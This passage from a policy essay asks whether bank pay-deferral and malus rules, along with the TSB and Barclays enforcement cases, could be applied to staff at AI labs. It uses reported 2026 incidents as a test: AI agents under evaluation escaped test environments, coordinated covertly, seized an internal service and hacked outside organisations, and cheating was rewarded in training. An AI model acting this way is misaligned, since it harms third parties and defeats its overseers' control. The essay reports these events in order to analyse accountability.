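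Fifteen people may be too few at a company where thousands are highly paid. Reviewing the top 2% of earners would cover 100 people, which is still manageable, and the review would not automatically defer anyone's pay. But even a much longer list could miss an engineer on ordinary pay who configures the test environment, so the lab would also have to identify influential people by criteria other than pay.

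## The 2026 AI agent incidents as a check on coverage

In 2026, AI agents from four labs broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The setup of the test environments mattered a great deal in these incidents. They are therefore a useful check on whether a role test would have covered the people who approved, configured and supervised the evaluations, and who could have stopped them.

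These incidents can test coverage, but they can't show whether deferred pay would have prevented any of them. They also all happened during evaluations, so they are little help in judging how well a role test covers decisions about large training runs or releases.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the evaluation as routine. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure what its models could really do, but the report does not name the role that approved this.

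Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the release decision, which a role test covers well, never arose. A criterion for moving a model into internal use might have applied, since a small number of staff used the prototype for research.

Decisions by several groups of technical staff contributed to the incidents. Engineers had given the agents access to a shared internal service, which the agents used to exchange messages although they were meant to work separately. Other staff chose the 898 tasks in the evaluation. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, apparently because agents that could not succeed honestly looked for other ways to succeed. Researchers had also trained the prototype to be persistent, and its training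 had sometimes rewarded cheating.

OpenAI gives more detail about its chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. About a week later, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service, and responders discovered that the agents had been controlling it. They rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

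The on-call staff apparently knew in June that agents were exchanging messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered in early July. A role test would probably cover those leaders but not the on-call staff, who had the most relevant knowledge.

OpenAI does not say who allowed the evaluations to resume. It now plans to "clarify decision rights" over pausing activity and approving its restoration, which suggests that those rights were unclear. It mentions its Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee only as part of the review process for the investigation and the fixes.

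The outside investigation does not fill these gaps. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation process was outside its scope.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

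All four incidents happened in evaluations built by Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several labs. Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular supplied the environment. Anthropic blames the open connection on a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and writes that neither knew the connection was open. Either company could have checked beforehand or monitored the logs more closely. Anthropic does not identify who at either company was responsible for doing so.

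Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which left time to intervene, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide security campaign that began in April and redirected about 150 product engineers. The campaign missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". Senior security and safety staff, whom a role test would cover, presumably decide the scope of such a campaign.

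Someone at Anthropic clearly had the power to stop the evaluations, because the company halted all of them on 23 July, the day it began its review. Until then, nobody had known there was a problem, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. In that incident, according to Anthropic, the model attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, expresses doubt that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents it disclosed in July.

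In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, but after further analysis it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The first explanation would make the people who set up the tests responsible, and the second would add those who trained the models. A lab has to decide whose pay to defer before it knows the cause of an incident, so its list should include both groups.

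Anthropic suspects, but has not established, that flawed training environments contributed to the incidents. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about such flaws as false alarms.

The lack of detail about roles is partly deliberate. Anthropic follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which staff look for causes without assigning personal fault. This makes people more willing to report mistakes, but a lab that wanted to apply malus would need findings about individuals. It might have to run a separate investigation for pay decisions, and employees who expected one could become less candid.

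### Meta, Google and the shared tester

The same tester, Irregular, was involved in cases at two more labs. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside organisation during testing, and it blamed an error by Irregular (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). OpenAI also had a case involving Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face breach.

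Irregular's engineers gave a fictional target company a name without realising that it matched a real website. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explains that the environment had internet access by mistake and that a few models attacked the real site. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. If those deadlines came from the labs' release schedules, some of the time pressure came from people whom a role test would cover, but Irregular doesn't say who set the deadlines.

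It is also unclear how many setup decisions went wrong. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Irregular did not specify the total number of incidents. Neither Meta nor Google appears to have said publicly who ordered or supervised its tests.

### Who would have been covered

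The table applies the invented lab's role test. The results are inferences because none of the companies has published a full account of its internal roles.

| Role | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: approver of the evaluation | Unclear | Covered if a head of evaluation; OpenAI names no role |
| OpenAI: engineers who set up the environment | Only through manager | Head of infrastructure is covered |
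| OpenAI: staff who chose tasks and training rewards | Only through manager | Head of evaluation is covered; research leads may be |
| OpenAI: on-call staff who advised against stopping | Only through manager | Head of security is covered |
| OpenAI: leaders of incident response | Covered | Probably head security or safety functions |
| OpenAI: whoever allowed evaluations to resume | Unclear | OpenAI names no role |
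| Anthropic: author of the instructions to Claude | Only through manager | Head of evaluation is covered |
| Anthropic: whoever decided what to monitor | Covered | Probably a head of security or safety |
| Anthropic: manager of the work with Irregular | Unclear | Depends on seniority |
| Irregular: engineers and their managers | Missed | Another firm employs them |
| Meta and Google: whoever ordered the tests | Unclear | Neither company names a role |
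| AI agents that directed other agents | Missed | They have no pay to defer |

In all four unclear cases, someone had to decide that a test should go ahead or manage the firm that ran it. A role test is meant to find people with this kind of authority, so it is hard to judge the role test fairly without knowing who they were. The labs presumably know, and a regulator could ask them.

### Engineers who set up test environments

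Bank regulators face a similar problem when many junior people share authority, and they respond by covering the head of the group, as with the trading desk in the invented bank. This would work reasonably well for a lab's engineers. A head of infrastructure with pay at risk has a reason to insist on independent checks and to refuse a test that nobody has time to set up properly.

It doesn't fully solve the problem, however. A bank can add up its traders' limits to see how much risk a desk can take, but there is no comparable total for engineers' settings. One wrong setting may be enough to expose the outside world to a dangerous model. The manager also needs to hear about problems. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response apparently did not learn what the on-call staff knew.

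A rule that cut managers' pay only for risks they knew about could encourage them not to ask about risks. The UK duty to consider cuts for people who are responsible because of their role would help, because it applies even to managers who didn't know about the risk.

A lab could also name one owner for each high-risk evaluation and treat that person as a material risk taker. Like the signatories of a safety case, each owner would need the authority to refuse. Anthropic already has owners for its training environments. In spring 2026 it asked them to test and fix their environments, and required every repaired environment to be recertified before use in training. If the invented lab had 20 evaluation owners not already on its list, the total would rise from 34 to 54, or about 1.1% of staff.

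### Contractors on another firm's payroll

A lab can't defer the pay of people it doesn't employ. The bank rules partly deal with this by covering the head of the function that manages outsourcing of critical work. A lab rule should apply the same criterion to whoever manages outside testing. Otherwise, a lab could shorten its list of risk takers by hiring a contractor to run its evaluations.

Covering this manager would be useful at a lab like Anthropic, because the manager could have insisted on proof that Irregular's environment was sealed. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify isolation before each evaluation and monitor the model continuously. OpenAI (2026) has promised to review how it agrees scope, monitoring and stopping conditions with outside testers. If a manager let a test start without the agreed checks,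 the lab would have much firmer grounds for malus than if it had to prove poor judgement.

The contractor's own engineers would still not be subject to any pay rule, and no one at the labs would be responsible for the environment as a whole. Four labs used Irregular, so four managers might each have pay at risk for a different part of the same problem, and none could see the other labs' results.

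The lab could instead hold back part of the contractor's fee. The contractor would bear that cost, and its engineers might feel little of it. Holding back fees could also damage the contractor's independence as a tester, because the lab could punish honest testing by withholding money after an unwelcome result. At a minimum, the lab should be allowed to make deductions only for breaches of agreed security procedures.

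A regulator could instead require large testing companies to identify their own material risk takers. That would reach the right people, but the cost might drive small testers out of a field that needs more of them. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute would need a different arrangement, because their staff are accountable to the government and a lab should have no influence over their pay. In July, the institute found agents from two labs going beyond the limits of its tests. It contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, according to OpenAI.

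### Decisions passed to AI agents

AI agents made some of the decisions in the Hugging Face breach. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with each other and about 700 joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The agents also developed conventions for vetoing or halting each other's actions. These figures are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and it says such agents are often unreliable.

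A bank employee who directed that much risky activity would probably be a material risk taker. An agent has no bonus to lose, so a pay rule must apply to a responsible human. The rule could extend the group-head criterion by treating the person who launches or supervises a set of agents as the head of a group.

This criterion works best when agents stay within the authority they were given. OpenAI's agents did not, and a list of delegated powers would have shown nobody with permission to attack Hugging Face. The criterion has the same weakness at banks when a trader evades a limit. For agents, it should therefore depend on both what the lab allows them to do and what they could reach if containment failed.

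Labs are also giving software the power to stop tests. Anthropic has built a program, called a classifier, that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI is working on tools to end evaluations when staff don't respond to an alert. A lab could cover the people who decide when this software intervenes and who can override it. There are probably few of them, and their decisions should be easy to record.

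Finding the responsible person will be harder as agents do more of the work, including the checking. Anthropic relied on AI agents for its first search for incidents, and that search missed the transcripts containing the January case. When Anthropic widened the search, it used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts.

A lab should at least record who delegated each major piece of work to an agent and who checked the result. A role test can always identify a research lead as the supervisor of a thousand agents, even if the lead has no realistic way to follow what the agents are doing.

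## How bank regulators enforce the rules: the TSB and Barclays cases

A record of who was responsible for a decision matters only if someone acts on it. In UK banking, the board can cut a person's pay, and the regulators can penalise the bank or, under a separate set of rules, the person. The cases at TSB and Barclays involved all three of these measures.

### The tools, from mildest to most severe

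Supervision of pay starts with documents. The largest banks send the PRA a yearly list of their material risk takers and a remuneration policy statement, in which they explain how their pay arrangements comply with the rules. Supervisors can also ask for records of the staff a bank has excluded from the list.

If the documents are unsatisfactory, the regulators can review the bank's practices themselves or require a report from an outside expert, called a skilled person. They can then order the bank to change its practices. Most banks would probably change them before being ordered to, because they need the same supervisors' approval for many other things.

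The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 also lets the regulators write rules that make certain prohibited terms in pay agreements void and provide for the recovery of money already paid. If a bank promised a trader a £1 million bonus with nothing deferred, the trader might be unable to enforce the promise. Unlike a fine on the bank, this gives employees a reason not to negotiate terms that break the rules.

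Public censure and fines come last, and the law sets no upper limit on a fine. Neither regulator appears to have publicly fined a bank for failing to identify a material risk taker, or for any other breach of the pay rules. Banks may be complying, or supervisors may be settling problems in private. Breaches may also go unnoticed, since leaving someone off a list does no visible harm until something else goes wrong.

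### The Senior Managers Regime

The public cases come from the Senior Managers Regime, which since 2016 has made named individuals answerable for specific parts of a bank. The regulators approve most senior managers before they start, and a written statement sets out each one's responsibilities. A bank must also give its senior managers certain responsibilities listed in the PRA's rulebook. The Bank of England notes that one of these is meeting the PRA's rules on outsourcing.

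Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules. If it doesn't, the regulator has to prove that the manager's steps fell short. An earlier law would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament changed it before it took effect.

The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, by the law firm Macfarlanes. Macfarlanes predicted more fines within two years, but public fines still appear to be rare.

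The regulators have begun to loosen the regime. In July 2025 they proposed giving firms more time to seek approval for a replacement when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly. The 2026 proposals go further and would end yearly certification of other staff and prior approval of some committee chairs. None of these changes appears to remove a senior manager's duty to take reasonable steps.

### TSB's failed migration

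TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, still ran on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, when the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for it in 2015. TSB's contract allowed it to stay on them until 2024. Sabadell wanted to move TSB to a new version of its own platform by the end of 2017, and the expected savings were part of its case for the takeover. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together called SABIS, would build, test and run the platform.

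TSB missed its first migration date, in November 2017, and moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and so did the technology in branches. The problems affected 1.9 million customers and took almost eight months to resolve fully. Returning to the Lloyds platform after the move was practically impossible.

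The migration and its aftermath cost £330 million, according to a Reuters report by Withers (2019), and TSB lost £105.4 million in 2018 after making a profit of £162.7 million the year before.

In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined TSB £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £18.9 million. According to the Bank of England, the combined fine would have been £69.5 million without a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB cites breaches of two of its Fundamental Rules, which are broad duties such as acting with due skill, care and diligence. The PRA did not base its fine on the pay rules.

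### What Carlos Abarca failed to check

Four months later the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer. Its *Final Notice* (2023) says he was responsible for the bank's technology, for designing and managing the migration, and for the bank's relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also named him as owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB, so he was supervising his former business, though the PRA did not count this against him.

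SABIS relied on 85 suppliers and regarded four as critical to the migration. On 5 April 2018 it sent Abarca a letter saying it was confident that the platform would be ready. Three of the critical suppliers had just confirmed that they were ready, and the fourth did so on 10 April. The PRA found that these assurances were partly statements of "good intention or expectation", and all but one mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

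Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims, and he did not ask for an updated letter once the remaining tests were done. On 17 April he told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation was reliable. The board's papers did not include the letter. He had also not made TSB formally reassess SABIS after the services it moved early, such as the mobile app and cash machines, had problems.

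TSB had required every executive to attest that their own department was ready. The attestations were identical, except for Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS. This suggests a weakness in identifying AI risk takers by who signs a safety case, because people can sign standard wording without checking much.

The PRA's criticism of Abarca was fairly narrow. It penalised him for supervising the supplier inadequately, while the technical faults lay mostly in configuration, capacity and coding. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the first migration date.

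The PRA calculated the fine in five steps:

1. It looked for any profit from the breach to take away and found none.
2. It took 15% of his income in the tax year before the breach ended. His income was £777,356.86, which gave £116,600.
3. It considered aggravating and mitigating factors and made no adjustment.
4. It decided that deterrence did not require a larger fine.
5. It deducted 30% because he settled early, leaving £81,620.

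Abarca therefore paid about 10.5% of one year's income, or roughly five and a half weeks' pay, five years after the migration. That might not do much to deter a technology manager who is considering a risky launch, although the damage to his career could be much worse.

### What happened to the bonuses

TSB had given senior staff "Sabadell Integration Awards" linked to the migration. The board's remuneration committee dealt with these awards and the ordinary bonuses in stages, which TSB describes in its *Annual Report and Accounts* for 2018, 2019 and 2022.

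| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| September 2018 | Freezes the migration awards |
| December 2018 | Pays £1,500 to each employee outside the executive committee |
| March 2019 | Pays no annual bonuses for 2018; older long-term awards lapse because TSB missed a profitability target |
| July 2019 | Cancels unvested migration awards because TSB had missed performance conditions for 2017 |
| After the December 2022 fines | Cancels all outstanding migration awards and other performance awards made during that period |

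Only the last decision clearly resembles malus for a risk management failure. The lapsed awards depended on performance targets, so staff would have lost them even if the regulators had found nothing wrong. Withers writes that executives "agreed to drop" their 2018 bonuses, whereas TSB's report attributes the decision to the committee.

TSB does not name Abarca in its account of the cancelled awards. He would have received no annual bonus for 2018, because nobody did, and he presumably lost any migration awards he still held. The amount is not public.

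TSB's chief executive, Paul Pester, gave up awards worth £2 million when granted, about 25 times Abarca's fine. After he stepped down in September 2018, TSB paid him £1.24 million for his notice period, mostly in salary and other fixed pay, which malus cannot reduce.

The freeze mattered more than the length of the deferral period. The failure was obvious within hours, but the regulators took another four years and eight months to finish their case against the bank. Under today's four-year minimum, a bonus awarded in March 2018 could have vested in full by March 2022, nine months before the fines. The PRA's evidence covers how quickly banks discover bad outcomes, but not how long it then takes to establish who was responsible. A deferral period needs to allow for that time too, unless the firm has the power to pause vesting while it investigates.

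The migration awards themselves may have been a mistake. If they paid out only when the migration went ahead, the people judging whether the platform was ready had a financial reason to say it was. TSB's reports don't give the awards' full conditions, and the PRA did not suggest that the awards influenced Abarca.

The cuts affected staff well beyond the executives. eFinancialCareers' *Horror as bank announces it will replace 2018 bonuses* (2018) reports that TSB had 64 material risk takers in 2017, who received bonuses averaging about £234,000. A former employee complained that it seemed "particularly harsh" for the bank to withhold awards from earlier years.

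He may have been right. In January 2018 TSB's risk oversight staff had warned that an April migration would be difficult without departing from the bank's own safeguards. If any of them held migration awards, they apparently lost them, as did the people who pressed ahead. Cutting both groups' awards alike gives staff little reason to speak up.

### Jes Staley at Barclays

The regulators have penalised Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, twice. In 2016 he tried to discover who had written anonymous letters criticising a newly hired colleague. In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined him a total of £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. Barclays' board also cut his 2016 bonus by £500,000 but kept him as chief executive.

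The second case concerned Staley's relationship with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2019 Staley approved a letter from Barclays telling the FCA that the two men did not have a close relationship. According to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), Staley had described Epstein in emails as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. Staley left Barclays in 2021. In 2023 the FCA decided to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles in financial services, and he challenged the decision.

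On 26 June 2025 the Upper Tribunal, the court that hears such challenges, upheld the ban. Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) reports that the tribunal found Staley had recklessly misled the FCA and breached three conduct rules. The rules covered integrity, openness with regulators and disclosure of information regulators would expect to receive.

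The tribunal also reduced the fine by 40%, to about £1.1 million. The Irish Times' *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2025) reports that the reduction reflected Barclays' refusal, after the FCA issued its decision, to let Staley receive deferred shares. Press reports in 2023 put the bonuses and shares he lost at about £17.8 million, far more than the fine before or after the reduction.

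Barclays could withhold Staley's shares only because it still had not released them two years after he left and four years after the letter. This is quite good evidence that deferral can hold someone to account after they change jobs. It is weaker evidence about whether deferral discourages risky decisions, because neither case against Staley involved lending, trading or technology.

### A few executives or a wider group

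One could conclude from these cases that regulators should hold a few named executives responsible and leave everyone else's pay alone. A regulator can examine a dozen people much more closely than several hundred. The executives also control the budgets and deadlines that make careful work possible. And a regulator can fine them without relying on the board to punish its own colleagues, which matters because banks have often applied malus without touching senior managers' pay.

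But the regulator has to prove that an executive personally failed, which takes years, and in the TSB case it imposed a small fine on one executive. Executives also depend on what technical staff report. If those staff gain from an early launch and lose nothing when it fails, holding their manager personally responsible may not change what they report.

Supporters of regulating both can reply that each makes the other more effective. Deloitte's *Compliance sanctions and adjustments to executive compensation* notes that the UK regulators expect senior people's variable pay to reflect the responsibilities assigned to them. TSB's own map of responsibilities connected the two groups by keeping executives "ultimately accountable" for migration work even if they had delegated it to a material risk taker. The board froze awards within five months, before any regulator had proved anything, and later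 used the outcome of the regulators' investigation to decide what to do with the awards.

The Staley ruling complicates this argument, because the board's action reduced the regulator's fine, so the two penalties partly replace each other. That seems fair to the individual, but a legislator who adds a pay rule to a system of fines shouldn't expect the full deterrent effect of both.

Two cases cannot settle which approach prevents more failures, and nobody appears to have compared the two approaches directly. Naming executives still seems the better place to start, because it forces a firm to decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Doing so would have been useful at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. Adding a pay rule for a wider group then helps most where the executive relies on other people's technical judgement, provided the board distinguishes those who raised problems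 from those who hid them.

Neither approach would have applied to the SABIS engineers who built TSB's platform, because they worked for a different company in the same group. TSB instead relied on warranties in the migration and technology contracts, and in its 2019 accounts it added £39.6 million to the amount it expected to recover under them.

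## Which regulator could enforce a pay rule on AI labs

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority could fine TSB because Parliament had given it authority over banks. A pay rule for AI labs would need a regulator with similar authority over them. Most frontier labs are in the United States, which has not finished writing a pay rule even for its banks.

### Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. Section 956 requires six federal agencies to jointly write regulations or guidelines against incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks, either because it is excessive or because it could lead to material losses. It covers financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the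 regulators of national banks, credit unions and housing finance.

Congress set a deadline of 21 April 2011. That month, the agencies published a proposal that would have required large institutions to defer at least half of their executives' annual incentive pay for at least three years. The proposal drew about 10,000 responses, most of them form letters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Act*. Several financial firms and trade groups asked for guidelines instead of binding rules, and some argued that mandatory deferral would make it harder to attract and keep vital employees. The agencies did not adopt the proposal.

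The SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016) was a new, more detailed version of the proposal. It divided institutions into three levels by size and would have applied the strictest rules to those with at least $250 billion in assets (Level 1) and those with $50 billion to $250 billion (Level 2). At both levels, pay deferral would have covered senior executives and "significant risk-takers", the American equivalent of material risk takers.

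An employee could become a significant risk-taker through pay or authority. The pay test covered the best-paid 5% of staff at a Level 1 institution and the best-paid 2% at Level 2. The authority test covered anyone who could commit or expose at least 0.5% of the institution's core capital, including voting members of a committee with that power. The 0.5% threshold is the same as in the EU's lending criterion, but the pay test is much broader than the EU's 0.3% criterion. At a bank with 12,000 employees, it would cover 600 people at Level 1 or 240 at Level 2, compared with 36 under the EU criterion.

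The proposal also had a condition that incentives make up at least a third of a person's pay, but two published summaries disagree about where it applies. The law firm Willkie (2016) applies it only to the pay test, while JD Supra's *Take Two* applies it to both tests. For example, the invented bank's lending-committee member, who votes on large loans but receives only 21% of her pay as a bonus, is a significant risk-taker on Willkie's reading but not on JD Supra's.

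Both supporters and opponents of a rule criticised the pay test. In *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Incentive Based Compensation Arrangements* (2023), a letter to the six agencies, a group of organisations argued that a 5% cut-off would miss lower-paid risk-takers. The Center On Executive Compensation, which opposed the framework, objected that the test would cover highly paid people regardless of the risk they pose. Both criticisms are sound and would apply to the invented lab, where the best-paid 5% would be 250 people.

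The remedies were somewhat tougher than the UK's current ones. A Level 1 institution would have had to defer at least 60% of a senior executive's incentive pay and 50% of a significant risk-taker's, for up to four years. It could have clawed back each part for seven years after that part vested, so the last instalment would have been recoverable until about 11 years after the award. The UK's seven-year minimum starts at the award. American banks would also have had to consider cutting the pay of people who took inappropriate risks even if no loss followed, which is the kind of trigger a lab would need.

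The 2016 proposal also limited stock options to 15% of incentive pay, according to the organisations' letter. The agencies worried that options reward employees for gains but may not respond enough to losses. A similar limit could considerably affect labs such as Anthropic, which has paid senior people partly in options.

### Why the agencies never finished

In late 2016 the regulators expected to complete the rule in 2017. After the change of administration they planned a different proposal but never issued it. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks in 2023 revived interest in the rule. In May 2024 four of the six agencies proposed the 2016 text again and asked about possible changes, such as a simpler definition of a significant risk-taker. The FDIC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* noted at the time that the Federal Reserve had not joined and that the SEC had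 only put the subject on its agenda.

The FDIC's board authorised publication of the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, only if all six agencies approved. Not all of them did, so it was never published there, as Reed (2025) explained to the board in *Withdrawal of Proposed Rules*. In March 2025 the FDIC withdrew its staff's authority to publish it. The SEC moved the rule to its list of long-term projects the same year, according to Dunshee (2025) in *Reg Flex Agenda*. The rule's absence from the SEC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2026) proves little, because that document lists only projects that need an analysis of their effect on small businesses.

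The GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, attributes the delay to disagreement among the agencies' leaders over whether the rule should set general principles or specific, stringent requirements. The GAO recommended that the six agencies finish the rule as soon as practicable. All six agreed, but American Banker's *GAO* judged that they were unlikely to finish it soon.

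Section 956 still gives the agencies legal authority to write a pay rule, but Congress required them to act jointly, so any one agency could delay the others. No default rule took effect when the deadline passed. The agencies also had to write one rule for both banks and hedge funds, which pay people very differently. A rule for AI labs would face a similar problem, because Google DeepMind belongs to a conglomerate whose share price depends on much more than AI.

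The EU and the UK have run similar tests for years, so the tests themselves appear workable. But the US did not act quickly even on banks, which already had supervisors and had just gone through a crisis that many people blamed partly on pay, so quick American action on labs seems unlikely.

### What the United States has instead

Bank supervisors review pay through ordinary examinations. Between 2017 and 2022 they examined executive pay at 15 of the 21 large banks in the GAO's review and raised ten concerns at eight institutions. One of the eight, the parent of a bank that failed in 2023, was still correcting the problem when the bank failed.

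In the GAO's comparison, executive pay at the three failed banks looked similar to pay at their peers. Incentives made up a median of 86% of executive pay at the failed banks and 83% at the peers, and all the packages included some protection against risk. Pay may not have caused the failures, or the protections may have been too weak at all the banks. It is hard to tell from only three failures.

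The organisations that wrote to the agencies in 2023 preferred a binding rule to this kind of supervision. They argued that examiners decide case by case and in private, and that a new administration can easily change guidance. They also cited Gary Cohn, a former president of Goldman Sachs, who refused to return $10 million after a bribery scandal at the bank. A rule that deferred more pay would have made his consent less important.

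One American pay rule does apply to a frontier lab. Another part of Dodd-Frank requires listed companies to recover some executive pay if they have to correct their accounts. Anthropic's executives should be subject to this rule now that its shares are listed, whereas OpenAI is still private. But only an accounting error triggers the rule, so an executive would lose no pay under it for approving a dangerous model. The rule also covers only pay tied to financial results, which generally excludes shares that vest only with time.

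A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in 2026 would extend clawback at banks by making the FDIC recover all or part of what executives of a large failed bank received in the previous three years. Coleman (2026), in *Bipartisan Group Of Senators Re-introduces Banker 'Clawback' Legislation*, warns that the bill could discourage good managers from joining a struggling bank, and that some failures result from gradual losses nobody could reasonably predict. The bill would also be a poor model for labs because it applies only when the company fails, and a lab could cause a disaster and remain profitable.

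### What AI regulators can demand

Existing AI laws give regulators documents and reports about safety but little control over pay. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for lab staff, summarises the main laws. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's AI Act applies to models available in the EU from 10^25 operations, unless the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, grants a waiver.

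| Regulator | What it receives or can demand | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Incident reports, information, and access to test models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | Incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use; labs must also publish their safety frameworks | $1 million per violation |
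| New York's attorney general and financial regulator | Much the same as California, but incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU could fine OpenAI up to about $390 million, based on its reported 2025 revenue of $13 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than the $1.5 million in stock that OpenAI reportedly paid its average employee that year.

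SB 53 could make a lab's promise about pay enforceable, although it contains no pay rules itself. Every large developer must publish a safety framework, and the state can penalise a developer that fails to comply with it. If a lab promised in its framework to defer the pay of everyone on its release committee, breaking that promise could apparently lead to a fine. The total might depend on whether a court counted one violation or one for each person. The lab could also remove the promise later, and would then no longer be bound by it.

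New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires more detailed frameworks than California does. It places an office to oversee AI developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office seems a promising candidate to enforce a pay rule, but it has no mandate over the bonuses of AI developers' staff.

In the UK, the PRA and FCA understand pay deferral well but have no authority over AI labs as such, and no frontier AI law gives them any. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

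### The EU code of practice and staff incentives

The closest thing to a pay provision in current AI regulation is in the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which sets out steps that developers can take to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that signed its safety and security chapter, but Meta declined.

Under the chapter, signatories should define who is responsible for managing systemic risks (large-scale risks such as cyberattacks or loss of control of a model) at each level, from the board to operational teams. This resembles a role test, because a lab that has assigned these responsibilities has already identified many of the people a pay rule should cover. Signatories should also give risk management teams enough resources and let staff openly challenge decisions about risk.

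Kodama and Chen summarise the code's requirement on incentives as keeping risk management staff "independent and incentivized to correctly estimate risk". Labs can choose how to do this. The code doesn't require deferral, malus or clawback, and it sets no amounts or periods.

This is closer to the bank rule for control functions than to the rule for material risk takers, and it could support the proposal to pay evaluators in cash. The AI Office could ask a signatory how it pays these people and why that encourages accurate estimates. The same words are a weak basis for requiring malus for a research lead who approves a training run, because the lead may not be part of risk management.

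The code is voluntary, but a lab that doesn't sign it, such as Meta, must still show by other adequate means that it meets the AI Act's requirements. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Labs therefore have a reason to sign, and a signatory that ignored the passage on incentives would weaken its evidence of compliance. Enforcement was due to start in August 2026, a year after the Commission began expecting signatories to comply.

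The code's rules on incidents may be more useful to a pay regulator than its wording on incentives. After a serious incident, a signatory must give the AI Office a root cause analysis and a description of the chain of events. It must submit the final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keep the documentation for at least five years. That is long enough for a four-year deferral period but not for a seven-year clawback period, so a pay rule would need its own record-keeping requirement.

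### What a pay regulator would need

The regulator would first need legal authority over pay itself, including a power to make prohibited contract terms void, like the one UK regulators have. In California, the Labor Code generally bars employers from taking back wages they have already paid, which can include bonuses. A lab that added clawback to its contracts might therefore be unable to use it unless the legislature made an exception. Malus is safer, provided the contract makes clear that the employee hasn't yet earned the money.

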